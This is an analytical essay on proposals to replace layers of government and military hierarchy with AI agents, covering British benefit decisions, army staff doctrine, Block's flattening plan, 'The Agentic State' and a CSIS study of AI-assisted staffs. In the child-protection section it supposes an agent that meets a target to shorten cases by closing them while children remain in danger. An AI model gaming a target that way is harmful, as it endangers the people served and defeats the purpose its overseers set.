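# AI-based flattening of governments and armed forces, and the risks of automated state decisions

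## What the layers of a ministry and an army do

Governments and armed forces are hierarchies. A minister or a general sets an aim, thousands of clerks or soldiers carry it out, and several layers of managers or commanders stand in between. Layers cost money and slow decisions down, so reformers keep trying to thin them out. Removing whole layers is called flattening. Cutting posts within a layer is not flattening, because the number of layers stays the same. Some executives, officials and defence analysts now argue that AI agents could take over much of the layers' work, such as collecting reports, chasing deadlines and briefing superiors, and that large organisations would then need fewer people in the middle. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools such as databases and e-mail, with limited supervision.

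A company that removes layers of management mostly risks its own money. A state that does the same also risks weakening accountability, which is the duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. It may also concentrate power, meaning here that decisions need the cooperation of fewer people. How serious these risks are depends on what the people in those layers do.

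### One benefit claim

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs most social security. The DWP's *Principles of Decision Making and Evidence*, a guide for its officials, includes the case of Sandy, who claims Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, as a single person. The DWP later learns that she lives with a partner who works full time. An official determines that the two are living together as a married couple, and her award ends.

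The clerk who first deals with Sandy adds information about who she is, where she lives and what she earns. A decision maker, the DWP's term for an official who rules on claims, then applies the law to those facts. One person may do both jobs, although the department separates certain functions for security. Much of this work is mechanical, but not all of it. A claimant who misses a medical examination for a sickness benefit can keep the benefit by showing good cause, which no statute defines. The official must decide whether a reasonable person would probably have acted the same way, given, for example, the claimant's health or a delay in the post. Sometimes the law also gives an official discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case. The DWP requires that choice to be reasonable and unbiased.

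In law, though, section 8 of the Social Security Act 1998 gives the decision to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, not to the clerk or the decision maker. The Court of Appeal accepted in the *Carltona* case of 1943 that a minister could not take every such decision in person, and may authorise suitable officials to act in the minister's name. The DWP adds the condition that the minister must be satisfied that these officials have the training and experience for it.

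So the legal chain has two links, the official who decides and the minister who answers to Parliament. The managerial chain is much longer and includes team leaders, office managers, directors and the permanent secretary (the department's most senior official). These managers may never open Sandy's file, but they make the *Carltona* condition true by training the decision maker, checking a sample of the work, noticing when two offices treat the same facts differently, and warning the minister when a rule produces absurd results.

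Headquarters also checks legality in a way that one official could hardly manage alone. The DWP's *Advice for decision making* (2013), which includes the guide, also contains many memos to decision makers. One from 2026 concerns an Upper Tribunal ruling, *Friedman*, on when a claimant's written commitment to look for work counts as the most up-to-date version. Through such memos, a judgment in one person's case reaches every office that handles similar cases. Decision makers must follow the approved guidance, and when in doubt they can ask a specialist unit in Leeds.

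If Sandy thinks the decision is wrong, officials can change it, or she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent court for such disputes. She can appeal against what the DWP calls the outcome decision, here the end of her award, but not separately against the finding about her partner, although her whole argument may depend on it. Somebody therefore has to keep findings and outcomes separate in the file, because a notice that confuses them is defective.

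### One operation order

An army's order travels in the other direction. A corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, might be told to seize a river crossing. The order passes down through division, brigade, battalion and company to the platoon, a few dozen soldiers under a junior officer. The commanders at these levels form the line, in which each takes orders from one superior and gives orders to several subordinates. Commanders of the larger units also have a staff, officers who gather information, plan and coordinate for them but do not command. In a ministry, likewise, the managers above Sandy's decision maker are line, and the lawyers and guidance writers at headquarters are staff.

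The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations*, since replaced, sets out a fixed sequence for staff work. The staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, tests and compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one and writes the order. It also sends warning orders so that the units below can start preparing before the plan is complete. Each headquarters then adds detail that the one above could not supply. In a river crossing, for example, corps names the crossing site and allots bridging equipment and artillery. Division and brigade assign areas and times so that units do not collide or shell one another. Battalion and company divide the work in each sector into tasks, and the platoon leader, who can see the riverbank, picks the route.

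The line of command adds authority. Under *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's current doctrine on the subject, commanders can delegate authority to subordinates but remain solely responsible for what those subordinates do, much as a minister does under *Carltona*. Staff officers may also settle routine matters, but only on the commander's authority. Commanders, staffs and subordinates must all ensure that their decisions comply with American and international law. An unlawful order from corps would therefore have to pass through five more commanders, each bound by that duty, before a platoon acted on it.

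Layers also provide trained successors. A commander may be killed, wounded or asleep, so the U.S. Army expects seconds in command to be ready to take over at any time, and commanders to train them continually for it. Lower commands also prepare officers for higher ones over a career. Armies rarely hire a brigade commander from outside, and usually choose someone who has already led a company and a battalion.

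None of this requires each level to dictate to the next. American doctrine favours mission command, in which orders, as the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff describe them, focus on the purpose of an operation and leave subordinates to decide how to carry it out. The practice is based on the premise that no one person ever knows enough to make every important decision in a battle. The U.S. Army traces the idea to Prussian reformers, who also appear in the history that the technology executive Jack Dorsey and the investor Roelof Botha give in their case against layers.

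Each layer of command adds delay. An old army rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time on its own planning and leave the rest to the units below. If a corps has 72 hours, and the corps, division, brigade, battalion and company each take a third of the time that reaches them, the platoon leader is left with 72 × (2/3)⁵, or about nine and a half hours. With three headquarters instead of five, the platoon leader would have about 21 hours. Warning orders reduce the loss by letting the lower levels plan in parallel, but the delay explains why soldiers find flattening attractive.

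### Written rules and front-line judgement

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the classic account of such organisations. His model of bureaucracy is an "ideal type", a deliberately pure version with which real offices can be compared. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) puts a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound and impersonal body of public servants at the core of the model.

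Weber's *Bureaucracy*, part of a work published after his death, lists the features of a bureaucracy, and most of them appear in Sandy's case. Each office has a fixed area of duties and powers. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials work from written files and have expert training. They apply general rules, whereas older regimes granted privileges and favours case by case.

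In Weber's account, a higher office may not simply take over the business of a lower one where defined competence is fully in force. This rule matters more for flattening than the better-known parts of his account. Rulers of earlier empires, by contrast, did their most important work through personal trustees and court servants, whose powers had no precise limits and lasted only for the case at hand. A layer to which the law grants its own competence therefore relays messages and also holds state authority that those at the top cannot take over at will. *Carltona* officials have no such competence, because they act purely in the minister's name.

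Weber's picture still fits government well enough to make AI agents hard to oversee. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials and found that separate units handled data protection, security and similar checks, and became involved at set events such as the start of a project. Oversight mostly stopped after approval. An agent that acts continuously across several departments' databases does not fit within any one unit's responsibilities. The sample is small, and all six officials were recruited through an AI course that the first author coordinated, so it cannot represent the public sector as a whole. However, the mismatch they describe follows from the way oversight is divided among units.

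Rules also don't cover every case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied police officers, teachers, welfare workers and judges in American cities, and argued that their decisions and routines effectively become public policy. Legislators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but an official with a crowded waiting room decides how they apply to each person. Lipsky argued that this discretion persists because many situations are too complicated for a programmed format, and because people want officials to respond to individual circumstances as well as to be impartial. Adding rules may not reduce discretion. Welfare regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could only enforce them selectively.

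Lipsky's notion of discretion goes beyond legal discretion to include latitude that nobody granted. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure, adopted a rule to racially integrate its housing projects. Staff were to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked the rule and wanted to keep serving their traditional clientele of elderly, poor white tenants. They stretched the exceptions, coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and found some files but not others. Local managers failed to report vacancies, and the plan did not work. Although front-line latitude can soften a harsh rule, in this case staff used it to defeat a just one while the hierarchy was fully in place.

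### The arithmetic of layers

The number of layers an organisation needs depends on its span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager or commander. If every manager has a span of 8, then 4,096 workers need 512 managers, who need 64 managers above them, who need 8, who need one. That makes four layers of managers, counting the head, and 585 managers in total.

| Span of control | Managers at each level, from the bottom up | Layers | Managers in all |
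|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024; 256; 64; 16; 4; 1 | 6 | 1,365 |
| 8 | 512; 64; 8; 1 | 4 | 585 |
| 16 | 256; 16; 1 | 3 | 273 |
| 64 | 64; 1 | 2 | 65 |

If every manager has exactly *s* direct subordinates, as here, an organisation with *N* workers needs (*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1) managers. Raising the span from 8 to 64 halves the number of management layers and removes 520 of the 585 managers, but the whole organisation shrinks by only 11 per cent, from 4,681 people to 4,161.

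The effect of removing a layer also depends on which layer it is. In the four-layer version, 512 of the 585 managers are at the bottom, directly above the workers. Removing the 64 managers one level up means a report passes through one fewer manager, but it barely changes the payroll. Saving much money requires removing first-line supervisors, the people most likely to have seen the case. Either cut leaves the managers above the removed layer with 64 direct subordinates each instead of 8. A manager who spent a whole 40-hour week on subordinates would have five hours for each of 8, but under 38 minutes for each of 64.

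U.S. Army doctrine describes the same trade-off without fixing a number. Adding layers slows the movement of information up and down. Removing a layer leaves the commander above it with more units to supervise, and past some point the commander stops considering them individually and treats them as "a single, inflexible mass". The faster the situation changes, the fewer units one person can supervise closely. The doctrine quotes the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who estimated in 1921 that the average brain can effectively handle three to six others. He based this figure on a soldier's judgement rather than measurement, and a better way of handling information might well change it.

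### Automating a task, removing a layer, handing over a decision

People often conflate three changes when they discuss AI in government. Software may take over a task, such as adding up earnings or drafting a situation report. An organisation may remove a layer of its hierarchy. Or officials may hand over a decision to a system. This third change produces an automated decision, which is one that affects a person or operation and that a system makes without a human judging that case.

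According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, the DWP insists that it makes no automated decisions and uses automation only for rules-based processing steps. On that account, the department has automated some tasks, but people still make the decisions and all the managers above them remain.

A ministry or an army can remove a layer of its hierarchy without using any software. An army could abolish its brigade headquarters and have each division command its battalions directly. Human commanders would still make every decision, but there would be fewer of them, and each division commander would have more units to oversee.

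British law has allowed computers to make benefit decisions since 1998, with no change to anyone's place in the hierarchy. Lipsky had written in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines. Eighteen years later, section 2 of the Social Security Act, headed *Use of computers*, provided that a decision of the Secretary of State may be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Even when the computer decides, clerks may still collect the evidence and type it in by hand, and their team leaders may still supervise them. A writer in the barristers' magazine Counsel points out that the section presumes human responsibility for the computer, and that Parliament passed it long before large language models were in common use.

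Processing steps are harder to separate from decisions than the department's position implies. JUSTICE found that automation was in many cases leading to significant errors in decisions, and that claimants had difficulty learning why. If software miscalculates Sandy's partner's earnings and an official signs the result, a human has formally made the decision. Human review means that a person examines a system's output, before or after it takes effect, and has the power to change it. In Sandy's case, there was human review only if the official looked at the figure and could have changed it.

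## The case for replacing layers with AI agents

Some writers want AI agents to take over the work of middle managers in companies. Others have in mind caseworkers in government or staff officers in military headquarters.

### Hierarchy as a way of moving information

The boldest version of the case comes from business. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, published on 31 March 2026, Dorsey and Botha argue that a chain of managers mainly serves to move information, and that AI can now move it better. Both have an interest in the idea, since Dorsey runs Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, and Botha is one of its directors. Botha is also a partner at Sequoia, the venture capital firm that hosts the essay.

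Dorsey and Botha begin with the Roman legion. Eight soldiers shared a tent under a leader, ten tents made a century, six centuries a cohort, and ten cohorts a legion of roughly 5,000. At each level a named commander collected information from below and passed decisions down. Dorsey and Botha attribute this structure to the number of people one leader can manage, which they put at three to eight. Their own figures fit that range poorly, since a centurion had ten tents under him, but the argument works with any limit, because small spans mean many layers and slow information.

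After Napoleon destroyed Prussia's army at Jena in 1806, reformers created the General Staff, made up of trained officers who specialised in planning and coordination while others fought. Dorsey and Botha call this middle management before the term existed. Army engineers then brought this structure to the American railways. In the mid-1850s, after fatal train collisions, Daniel McCallum of the New York and Erie Railroad drew what the essay describes as the first organisational chart.

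On this account, managers are useful, as companies learned when they tried to do without them. Spotify returned towards conventional management as it grew. Zappos abolished management titles and lost many staff. Valve's flat structure was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha conclude that these firms had no way to coordinate thousands of people without managers, and that AI now provides one.

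Each manager at Block used to hold part of the picture of the company and relay it up and down the chain. The managers' replacement is a "world model", a continuously updated picture of the whole company. Because Block's staff work remotely, their plans, discussions, code and decisions already exist as records. Software reads these records and tracks what people are building, what is holding them up and where the money goes.

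A second model covers customers. Block often sees both sides of a payment, the buyer's through Cash App and the seller's through Square, and Dorsey and Botha trust payment data more than surveys. In their example, the software detects that a restaurant is about to run short of cash before a quiet season. Without a product manager designing the offer, it puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayments and offers it before the owner has looked for one. If the software needs a service that Block lacks, the company learns what to build next.

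People work at what the essay calls the edge, where the company meets the outside world. They deal with ethical questions, new situations and choices that could ruin the company. Dorsey and Botha reduce them to three roles:

- Individual contributors build and run the systems. The world model gives them the context that a manager used to supply.
- Directly responsible individuals each own a problem, such as the loss of merchants in one market, for perhaps 90 days, and can draw people from several teams.
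- Player-coaches still write code or design products, and also develop the people around them.

Dorsey and Botha's plan leaves no permanent middle layer. They do not explain who decides when two directly responsible individuals want the same engineers, the kind of dispute that a common superior routinely settles in a ministry or an army. They say that Block is in the early stages and that parts of the plan will probably break before they work.

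### What companies have done so far

Block laid off 4,000 people in February, about 40 per cent of its staff, before it published the theory, according to Munis (2026) in *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, written for Fortune. Dorsey credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams" and said that the business was strong. Gross profit in the previous quarter had risen 24 per cent year on year, to $2.87 billion. Block earned that profit before the layoffs, so it does not show how the flatter company performs.

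Block's cut almost certainly included many people who managed nobody. If every manager has *s* direct subordinates, managers make up roughly 1/*s* of the organisation, so they could account for 40 per cent of a workforce only if each had two or three subordinates on average. The headcount is not enough to determine how many layers Block removed.

Other companies have acted on similar ideas. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, partly to remove layers, and Munis put the ratio in Meta's AI team at 50 employees to one manager. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, cited a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry of 15,000 professionals, about 41 per cent of whom said their companies had trimmed management layers the year before. The figure does not separate companies that used AI to do the managers' work from those that simply wanted to save money.

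Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut roughly a fifth of its workforce while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those dismissed were "measurers", a group in which he included middle managers, lawyers, finance staff and internal auditors. A government that copied Cloudflare would be cutting their closest counterparts in the state, the lawyers and auditors who check whether ministers and officials have followed the law.

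Goldman judged the trend "far from mainstream" in June 2026, with the largest changes at technology companies that already had the digital systems for it. One of her interviewees, the head of a training company, estimated that a mid-level manager may spend a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people. If software made all those meetings unnecessary, a manager with 8 subordinates could take on 12 and give each the same attention as before. That would justify having fewer middle managers, but reaching 50 subordinates per manager, or removing middle managers entirely, would require AI to take over much more of the job than the meetings.

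### Government by target

Block can check its world model against what customers pay for, but a benefits office has no such signal because Sandy, the Universal Credit claimant, cannot take her claim to a competitor. In the civil version of the argument, numerical targets take the place of customer payments.

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, May 2025) compares the coming change to the invention of the bureaucratic state in the nineteenth century. Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of Estonia. The paper divides government into ten "functional layers", meaning areas of work such as procurement rather than levels of management.

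In the scheme Ilves and colleagues propose, leaders give an agent a goal and a measure of success. One agent might have to approve 90 per cent of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. It would read the application, check it against the rules, draft the permit and change its methods if it fell behind. Another would decide routine benefit claims with over 97 per cent accuracy, explain each decision in plain language and flag unusual cases. At exactly 97 per cent, it would get 30,000 of every million claims wrong. Ilves and colleagues do not compare that with officials' current error rate.

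| Area of work | What agents would do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, permits, licences | Decide routine cases from start to finish | Exceptions, high-value decisions, choice of targets |
| Rule-making | Adjust detailed rules, thresholds and requirements | Broad social goals, which legislators set |
| Crisis response | Raise alert levels, send repair teams, issue first public messages | Supervision of a response already under way |
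| Procurement | Scan the market, recommend a procedure, negotiate with suppliers | Price ceilings, acceptable risks, service levels |

Ilves and colleagues accept that older software failed because many cases do not fit a programmed format, much as Lipsky argued. That software needed tidy data and fixed steps, but government files are full of scanned letters, free-text notes and incompatible databases. They expect agents to read such material, follow the intent of a policy and exercise judgement in all but the most complex or novel cases. They also expect less corruption, because the system would log every decision. A complete log would at least have exposed the selective handling of files in Boston's housing offices.

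The paper says little about removing managers, though it does mention an opportunity for "slimmer organisations". Automating decisions could still lead to fewer layers, because there would be fewer workers to manage. In the earlier example, 4,096 workers had 585 managers in four layers. If agents took over seven-eighths of the casework, 512 workers would remain, and with the same span of 8 they would need 73 managers in three layers. Dorsey and Botha's approach at Block depends instead on automating coordination.

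Ilves and colleagues want every agent to have a legal link to a responsible person or institution. They also want the system to record its reasoning, people to be able to contest or override high-risk decisions, and services to publish their error rates. A register would list each authorised agent, along with the means to shut it down. The state should own the part of the system that encodes the law and handles complaints, even if it rents the computers from private companies.

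They are less certain about how much human review to keep. They ask when it becomes "an unnecessary overhead", whether a citizen who insists on a human decision should have to accept a longer wait, and at what point an agent's output counts as a legitimate act of the state. For British benefits, the Social Security Act 1998 already settles the last question by allowing a computer to make the Secretary of State's decision.

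A second version followed in October 2025. According to *The Agentic State*, a summary that staff at the trade publication ComplexDiscovery wrote with the help of AI tools, this version has twelve areas instead of ten, with separate areas for agent governance, cybersecurity and public finance. It also brings in more than 20 contributors, including Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's First Deputy Prime Minister, whom Ilves advises. Ilves's co-author, Manuel Kilian, runs the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, which published the May version and exists to promote new technology in government. Ilves and Kilian therefore both work professionally for the change they recommend.

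Kilian offers a milder picture in GovInsider's *Agentic state vision requires an ecosystem-wide approach to data innovation and stewardship*, describing government as "a bundle of workflows" and agents as digital co-workers that take over part of civil servants' work without taking it away. The World Economic Forum (2026), a co-founder of the Berlin centre, likewise promises that officials will keep full control over ethics, limits and final results. In *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026), the Inter-American Development Bank expects governments to delegate processes and concentrate on oversight and decision-making.

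These assurances are hard to reconcile with the efficiency claimed for agents. If an official must judge every benefit claim before a decision takes effect, the office still needs enough officials to do that. The large savings appear only when most decisions take effect without human review. Officials would then command the final results only by setting targets and being able to step in afterwards, which is much weaker control than deciding Sandy's case themselves.

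### Smaller staffs for faster wars

In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer apply the idea to military headquarters staffs. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the report in July 2025.

Modern military staffs still resemble Napoleon's. A typical NATO or American headquarters has numbered sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics, plans, communications, training, budgets and relations with civilians. Staffs grew with the mass armies and long fronts of the First World War, and again with the joint and coalition operations of the Second. Benjamin Jensen's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (Defense One, 2025) adds air, space and information as causes of growth, since each brought more reports to read and more decisions to prepare. Headquarters split the extra work into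 smaller processes and staffed each one, a pattern Jensen calls the "Napoleonic staff trap".

Adding people to a headquarters brings less and less benefit because they also have to coordinate with one another. Growing the staff from 50 to 500 raises the number of possible pairs of colleagues roughly a hundredfold, from 1,225 to 124,750, though few of those pairs ever need to speak. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that large staffs end up trying both to plan centrally and to run the execution, which undermines mission command.

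Large headquarters are also attractive targets. Chinese doctrine, as Jensen and Strohmeyer read it, calls for paralysing American decision-making with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range missiles. A staff that cannot disperse and re-form might not survive the first salvo. Smaller staffs are easier to disperse, but they would depend on data links and software that an enemy can also attack. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that relying on AI gives China more targets.

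The main benefit promised for AI agents is faster decisions, made in minutes instead of days. Under the old one-third rule, the platoon leader gets about nine and a half of the corps's 72 hours. If agents let each of the five headquarters above the platoon finish its planning in one hour, the platoon leader would have 67 hours without any level being removed. Faster staff work therefore weakens one of the main reasons for removing levels of command.

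The report proposes three ways to organise an AI-assisted staff, each loosely based on the work of a sociologist.

The **Networked Staff** is the design closest to today's military staff. Each function, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps a small human team and gains its own agent. The intelligence team and its agent work out what the enemy might do. That agent passes the result to the agent for artillery and missiles, which picks possible targets and checks the stock of ammunition. Officers review the output before it reaches the commander. The design draws on Bruno Latour's theory that people and objects form networks together. It works less well if an enemy cuts the links between agents, and the human checks can slow it down.

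The **Relational Staff**, modeled on Harrison White's sociology of networks, has the fewest people. Clusters of agents each run a complete planning cycle in seconds and produce rival plans. One cluster might plan to defend an area and wear the attacker down, while another plans to strike first. A human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses. The design depends on the switcher knowing enough to ask the right questions. Good switchers would be scarce, and Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that China might try to blackmail or assassinate them.

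The **Adaptive Staff** revises its plans continuously. A small staff, larger than the Relational one, works with a planning agent that draws on doctrine and military history. Operations agents then update the plan as supplies, unit readiness and the enemy's movements change. If the commander wants to defend a ridge and a river, the staff and the planning agent draft the options, the operations agents keep adjusting them, and people still make the decision. The idea comes from Andrew Abbott's work on how professions evolve. With constant revision, agents may wait for one more update, and the commander may be unable to trace why a recommendation changed.

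All three designs keep the commander and shrink the headquarters staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer say in passing that armed forces could move faster by becoming flatter, "managed more by algorithm than by hierarchical chains of command". But none of the designs specifies a level of command to remove, so they do not flatten the army.

### How CSIS tested the designs

The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on sociology, staff history, American doctrine and Chinese doctrine into Scale AI's Donovan platform. They then gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model had to show that it understood the three sociologists, imagine a staff based on each one's ideas, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade (typically of Taiwan), a missile and air strike campaign, and a landing. In three workshops, groups of about ten officers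 with more than ten years' service discussed the results. The models also scored the designs.

| Scenario | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Strike campaign | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall, as reported | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff because it had the highest overall score and because constant feedback seemed to suit an enemy who attacks communications. Its dispersed structure would also deny China a single set of valuable targets. They make an important exception for the early stages of a blockade, when the rules are unclear and a small clash could start a war. At that point they value the human judgement built into the Relational Staff, and cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

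The Relational Staff clearly won the landing scenario, which contradicts the report's headline claim that the Adaptive Staff scored highest in all scenarios. Jensen repeats that claim in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), where the design beats its alternatives "in each case". The Adaptive Staff's overall score also looks wrong. Its three scenario scores average 4.23, not 4.39, while averaging reproduces the other two totals exactly. The Adaptive Staff still comes first at 4.23, but by a smaller margin.

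A larger problem is that the models graded designs they had helped to invent and whose merits they had described. The report finds statistically significant differences between the designs, which shows that the models favoured some descriptions fairly consistently, but not that any such staff would win a battle. The researchers also did not score a conventional staff, so the scores cannot support the report's claim that smaller staffs produced more good options faster than traditional ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves call the results illustrative, and their first recommendation is several years of experiments.

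Matthew Strohmeyer, a co-author of the study, is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, whose platform the study used. He previously ran the Global Information Dominance Experiments at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office supported the report, which recommends that the office run a successor to those experiments. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but the scores come from a study whose sponsor and co-author both stand to gain from a favourable result.

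### The argument in premises

None of these writers defends every step below, and only Dorsey and Botha propose abolishing the middle layers entirely. Their combined case would justify a state in removing layers only if all of the following were true.

1. **Function.** Layers and staffs exist mainly to carry information, coordinate and plan, because one person can direct only a few others.
2. **Cost.** They do this work slowly and expensively, and in war they offer the enemy a target.
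3. **Records.** The work of a ministry or an army leaves records that are complete and accurate enough for software to build a current picture from them.
4. **Competence.** Agents can use that picture to coordinate, plan and decide routine cases at least as well as the people they replace, even when data are false or networks fail. A writer in Military Strategy Magazine identifies the suitability of large language models for military planning as a premise of the case for new staffs.
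5. **Targets.** Leaders can turn public purposes into measures that an agent can pursue without defeating the purpose.
6. **Remaining work.** Fewer people can still do whatever else the layers did, such as training successors and checking that orders are lawful.
7. **Power.** Authority moves to the people closest to the work, and those at the top do not gain a freedom to abuse power that the missing officials used to limit.
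8. **Correction.** The people who remain can notice an agent's mistakes and reverse them before they do serious harm.
9. **Accountability.** An identifiable person or institution still has to explain each decision and face the consequences.

Therefore governments and armed forces can remove layers and become faster and cheaper, without weakening accountability or concentrating power.

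## The case that layers do more than carry information

The argument for flattening assumes that layers of hierarchy exist mainly to move information. Dorsey and Botha are therefore unimpressed by companies that give every employee an AI assistant but leave the hierarchy as it was. For a state, adding assistants and keeping the hierarchy may be sensible. If the people in those layers also exercise judgment, train others and answer for decisions, faster information removes only one of the reasons for having the layers.

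Earlier office technology left staff posts in place. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes that the Pentagon's action officers, who handle its daily staff work, still make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices, essentially as their predecessors did in 1956. Canter, who has held such posts, calls this a dangerous failure to adapt. He wants agencies to automate much of this work, but warns that too much automation would weaken officials' critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. Automating only some offices would also cause problems, since a team that answers in minutes would still have to wait for one that takes a week.

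AI can also help existing departments work together. Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology* gives the example of removing details of secret sources from classified documents so that allies can read them. Software could do much of that tedious work without changing the organisational chart. Supporters of flattening can answer that organisations often keep posts out of habit, and that giving everyone an AI assistant would preserve the delays between layers. The dispute therefore depends on what the layers do besides passing on information.

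### Whether the Block model carries over

Dorsey and Botha's plan depends on work that leaves records software can read, on customers' payments as a signal of success, and on a company that pursues one owner's goal. A child-protection service meets these conditions poorly, as does an army brigade whose radios the enemy is jamming.

| Condition | Block | Child-protection service | Brigade under jamming |
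|---|---|---|---|
| Readable records | Plans, code and discussions are already digital | Long case notes omit much of what workers notice | Reports arrive late or never, and the enemy fakes some |
| Signal of success | Customers' payments | No equivalent; harm may stay hidden for years | Ground gained, which may turn out to be a trap |
| One goal | The company's | Split between social workers, health services and police | One chain of command, but units compete for reserves |

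*Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024) reports interviews with thirteen British practitioners, policy makers and academics. One said that an assessment draws on things that are hard to record, "like the feel of when you go into a house". Another feared that if software transcribed every word, families would stop making the casual remarks that often prove useful. A third complained that reports acquire extra wording on the way to approval so that they read well to managers. Software that relied on the file would lack the impressions gained from a visit and might get the embellished version of the report. The third complaint also counts against the layers, because the extra wording is added to satisfy them.

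Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested how much software could learn from such files. They worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. Its caseworkers write a plan for each family, with goals such as learning to control anger, and record what happens in case notes. Because the notes were too sensitive to send outside the agency, the researchers used Llama 3.1, a language model that can run on local computers. They used it to pick out the notes relevant to each plan's goals and compared its choices with their own. The tools could signal progress and departures from the plan, but they missed developments that took social-work training to recognise, which is where practitioners most wanted help. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model might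 well recognise more, but it would still miss anything the caseworkers hadn't recorded.

Dorsey and Botha's answer is to leave "the feeling in a room" to people at the edge. The social worker would still visit the house, and software would supply the background. But a manager in child protection also judges the evidence a second time. One practitioner in the British interviews explained that social workers already make the big decisions together with a manager, and must decide jointly with health services and police whether to open an investigation.

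Payments cannot replace that judgement, because families rarely choose to come under child protection and do not pay for it. The payments that do exist can be misleading. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) examined an American service that scored children's needs with a tool called CANS. Foster parents received more for a child with greater mental-health needs, so their pay fell when the child improved. Staff learned to enter whatever answers produced an acceptable rate. An AI agent that trusted the scores could easily overlook a foster home where children were getting better.

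This gaming happened in a service that had supervisors, so layers do not guarantee honest reporting. But supervisors were among those who knew how reliable the scores were and told the researchers. A flatter service would need another way to find out whether its scores were reliable.

A better target would not settle the matter either. The Canadian agency wanted shorter cases, but an agent told only to shorten them could succeed by closing them while children were still in danger. Ilves and colleagues would presumably add a second target for safety. Somebody would then have to decide how much risk to one child justifies how much intrusion into other families' lives, and police and health services have their own duties and might disagree. Block can settle such conflicts by asking what is good for the company. Even at Block, cutlefish points out in *TBM 414*, Dorsey's essay does not discuss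 who holds power once software has made everyone's work visible.

The brigade has a single chain of command, so the third condition fits it better. But a central picture of the battle goes out of date when the radios fail, just when people most need it. A battalion commander who knows the purpose of the operation and has a staff can still carry on. Advocates of AI staffs could propose giving each battalion its own agent, running on its own computers. That would shrink the battalion's staff but keep its headquarters, so the layer of command would remain.

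Even sympathetic readers of the Block plan have found gaps in it. Torniai, in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, calls it the most serious rethinking of corporate structure in years, but asks how an employee could challenge the world model's recommendation without a formal path for escalating the dispute. In a ministry, the next layer up provides that path. Lin (2026), in *AI Organizations Without Managers*, mostly welcomes the end of the pyramid but still considers hierarchy efficient in public health bureaucracies and wherever tasks are highly standardised and conditions stable. But standardised tasks are also the easiest to automate, so this exception may not protect such hierarchies for long.

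### Command as a human art

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) begin with the distinction in U.S. Army doctrine between the art of command and the science of control. The art is exercising authority through timely decisions and leadership, and it draws on intuition, experience and a sense of the troops' morale. The science consists of the procedures, networks and staff processes that support it. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI may assist with the science, but they fear that armies will perfect it and let the art decline, a concern that better records would not resolve.

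Much of their argument concerns trust. Mission command requires commander and subordinate to trust each other and share an understanding of the aim. Wilcox and Metcalf think this trust depends on an emotional bond that software cannot have with soldiers. They also take up difficult questions from the historian Lawrence Freedman about what happens if a subordinate's initiative replaces the original goal with a new one, or needs troops from the reserve or a neighbouring unit. Software could show both units the whole situation, but someone with authority over both would still have to choose between them.

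Wilcox and Metcalf also expect good staff officers to "own" a problem, treating it as if the outcome affected them personally. The officer who briefs a plan must understand it, because the officer, not the machine, will be responsible for the consequences. If using AI starts to weaken this understanding, Wilcox and Metcalf want the staff to stop and work without it until they understand the mission again.

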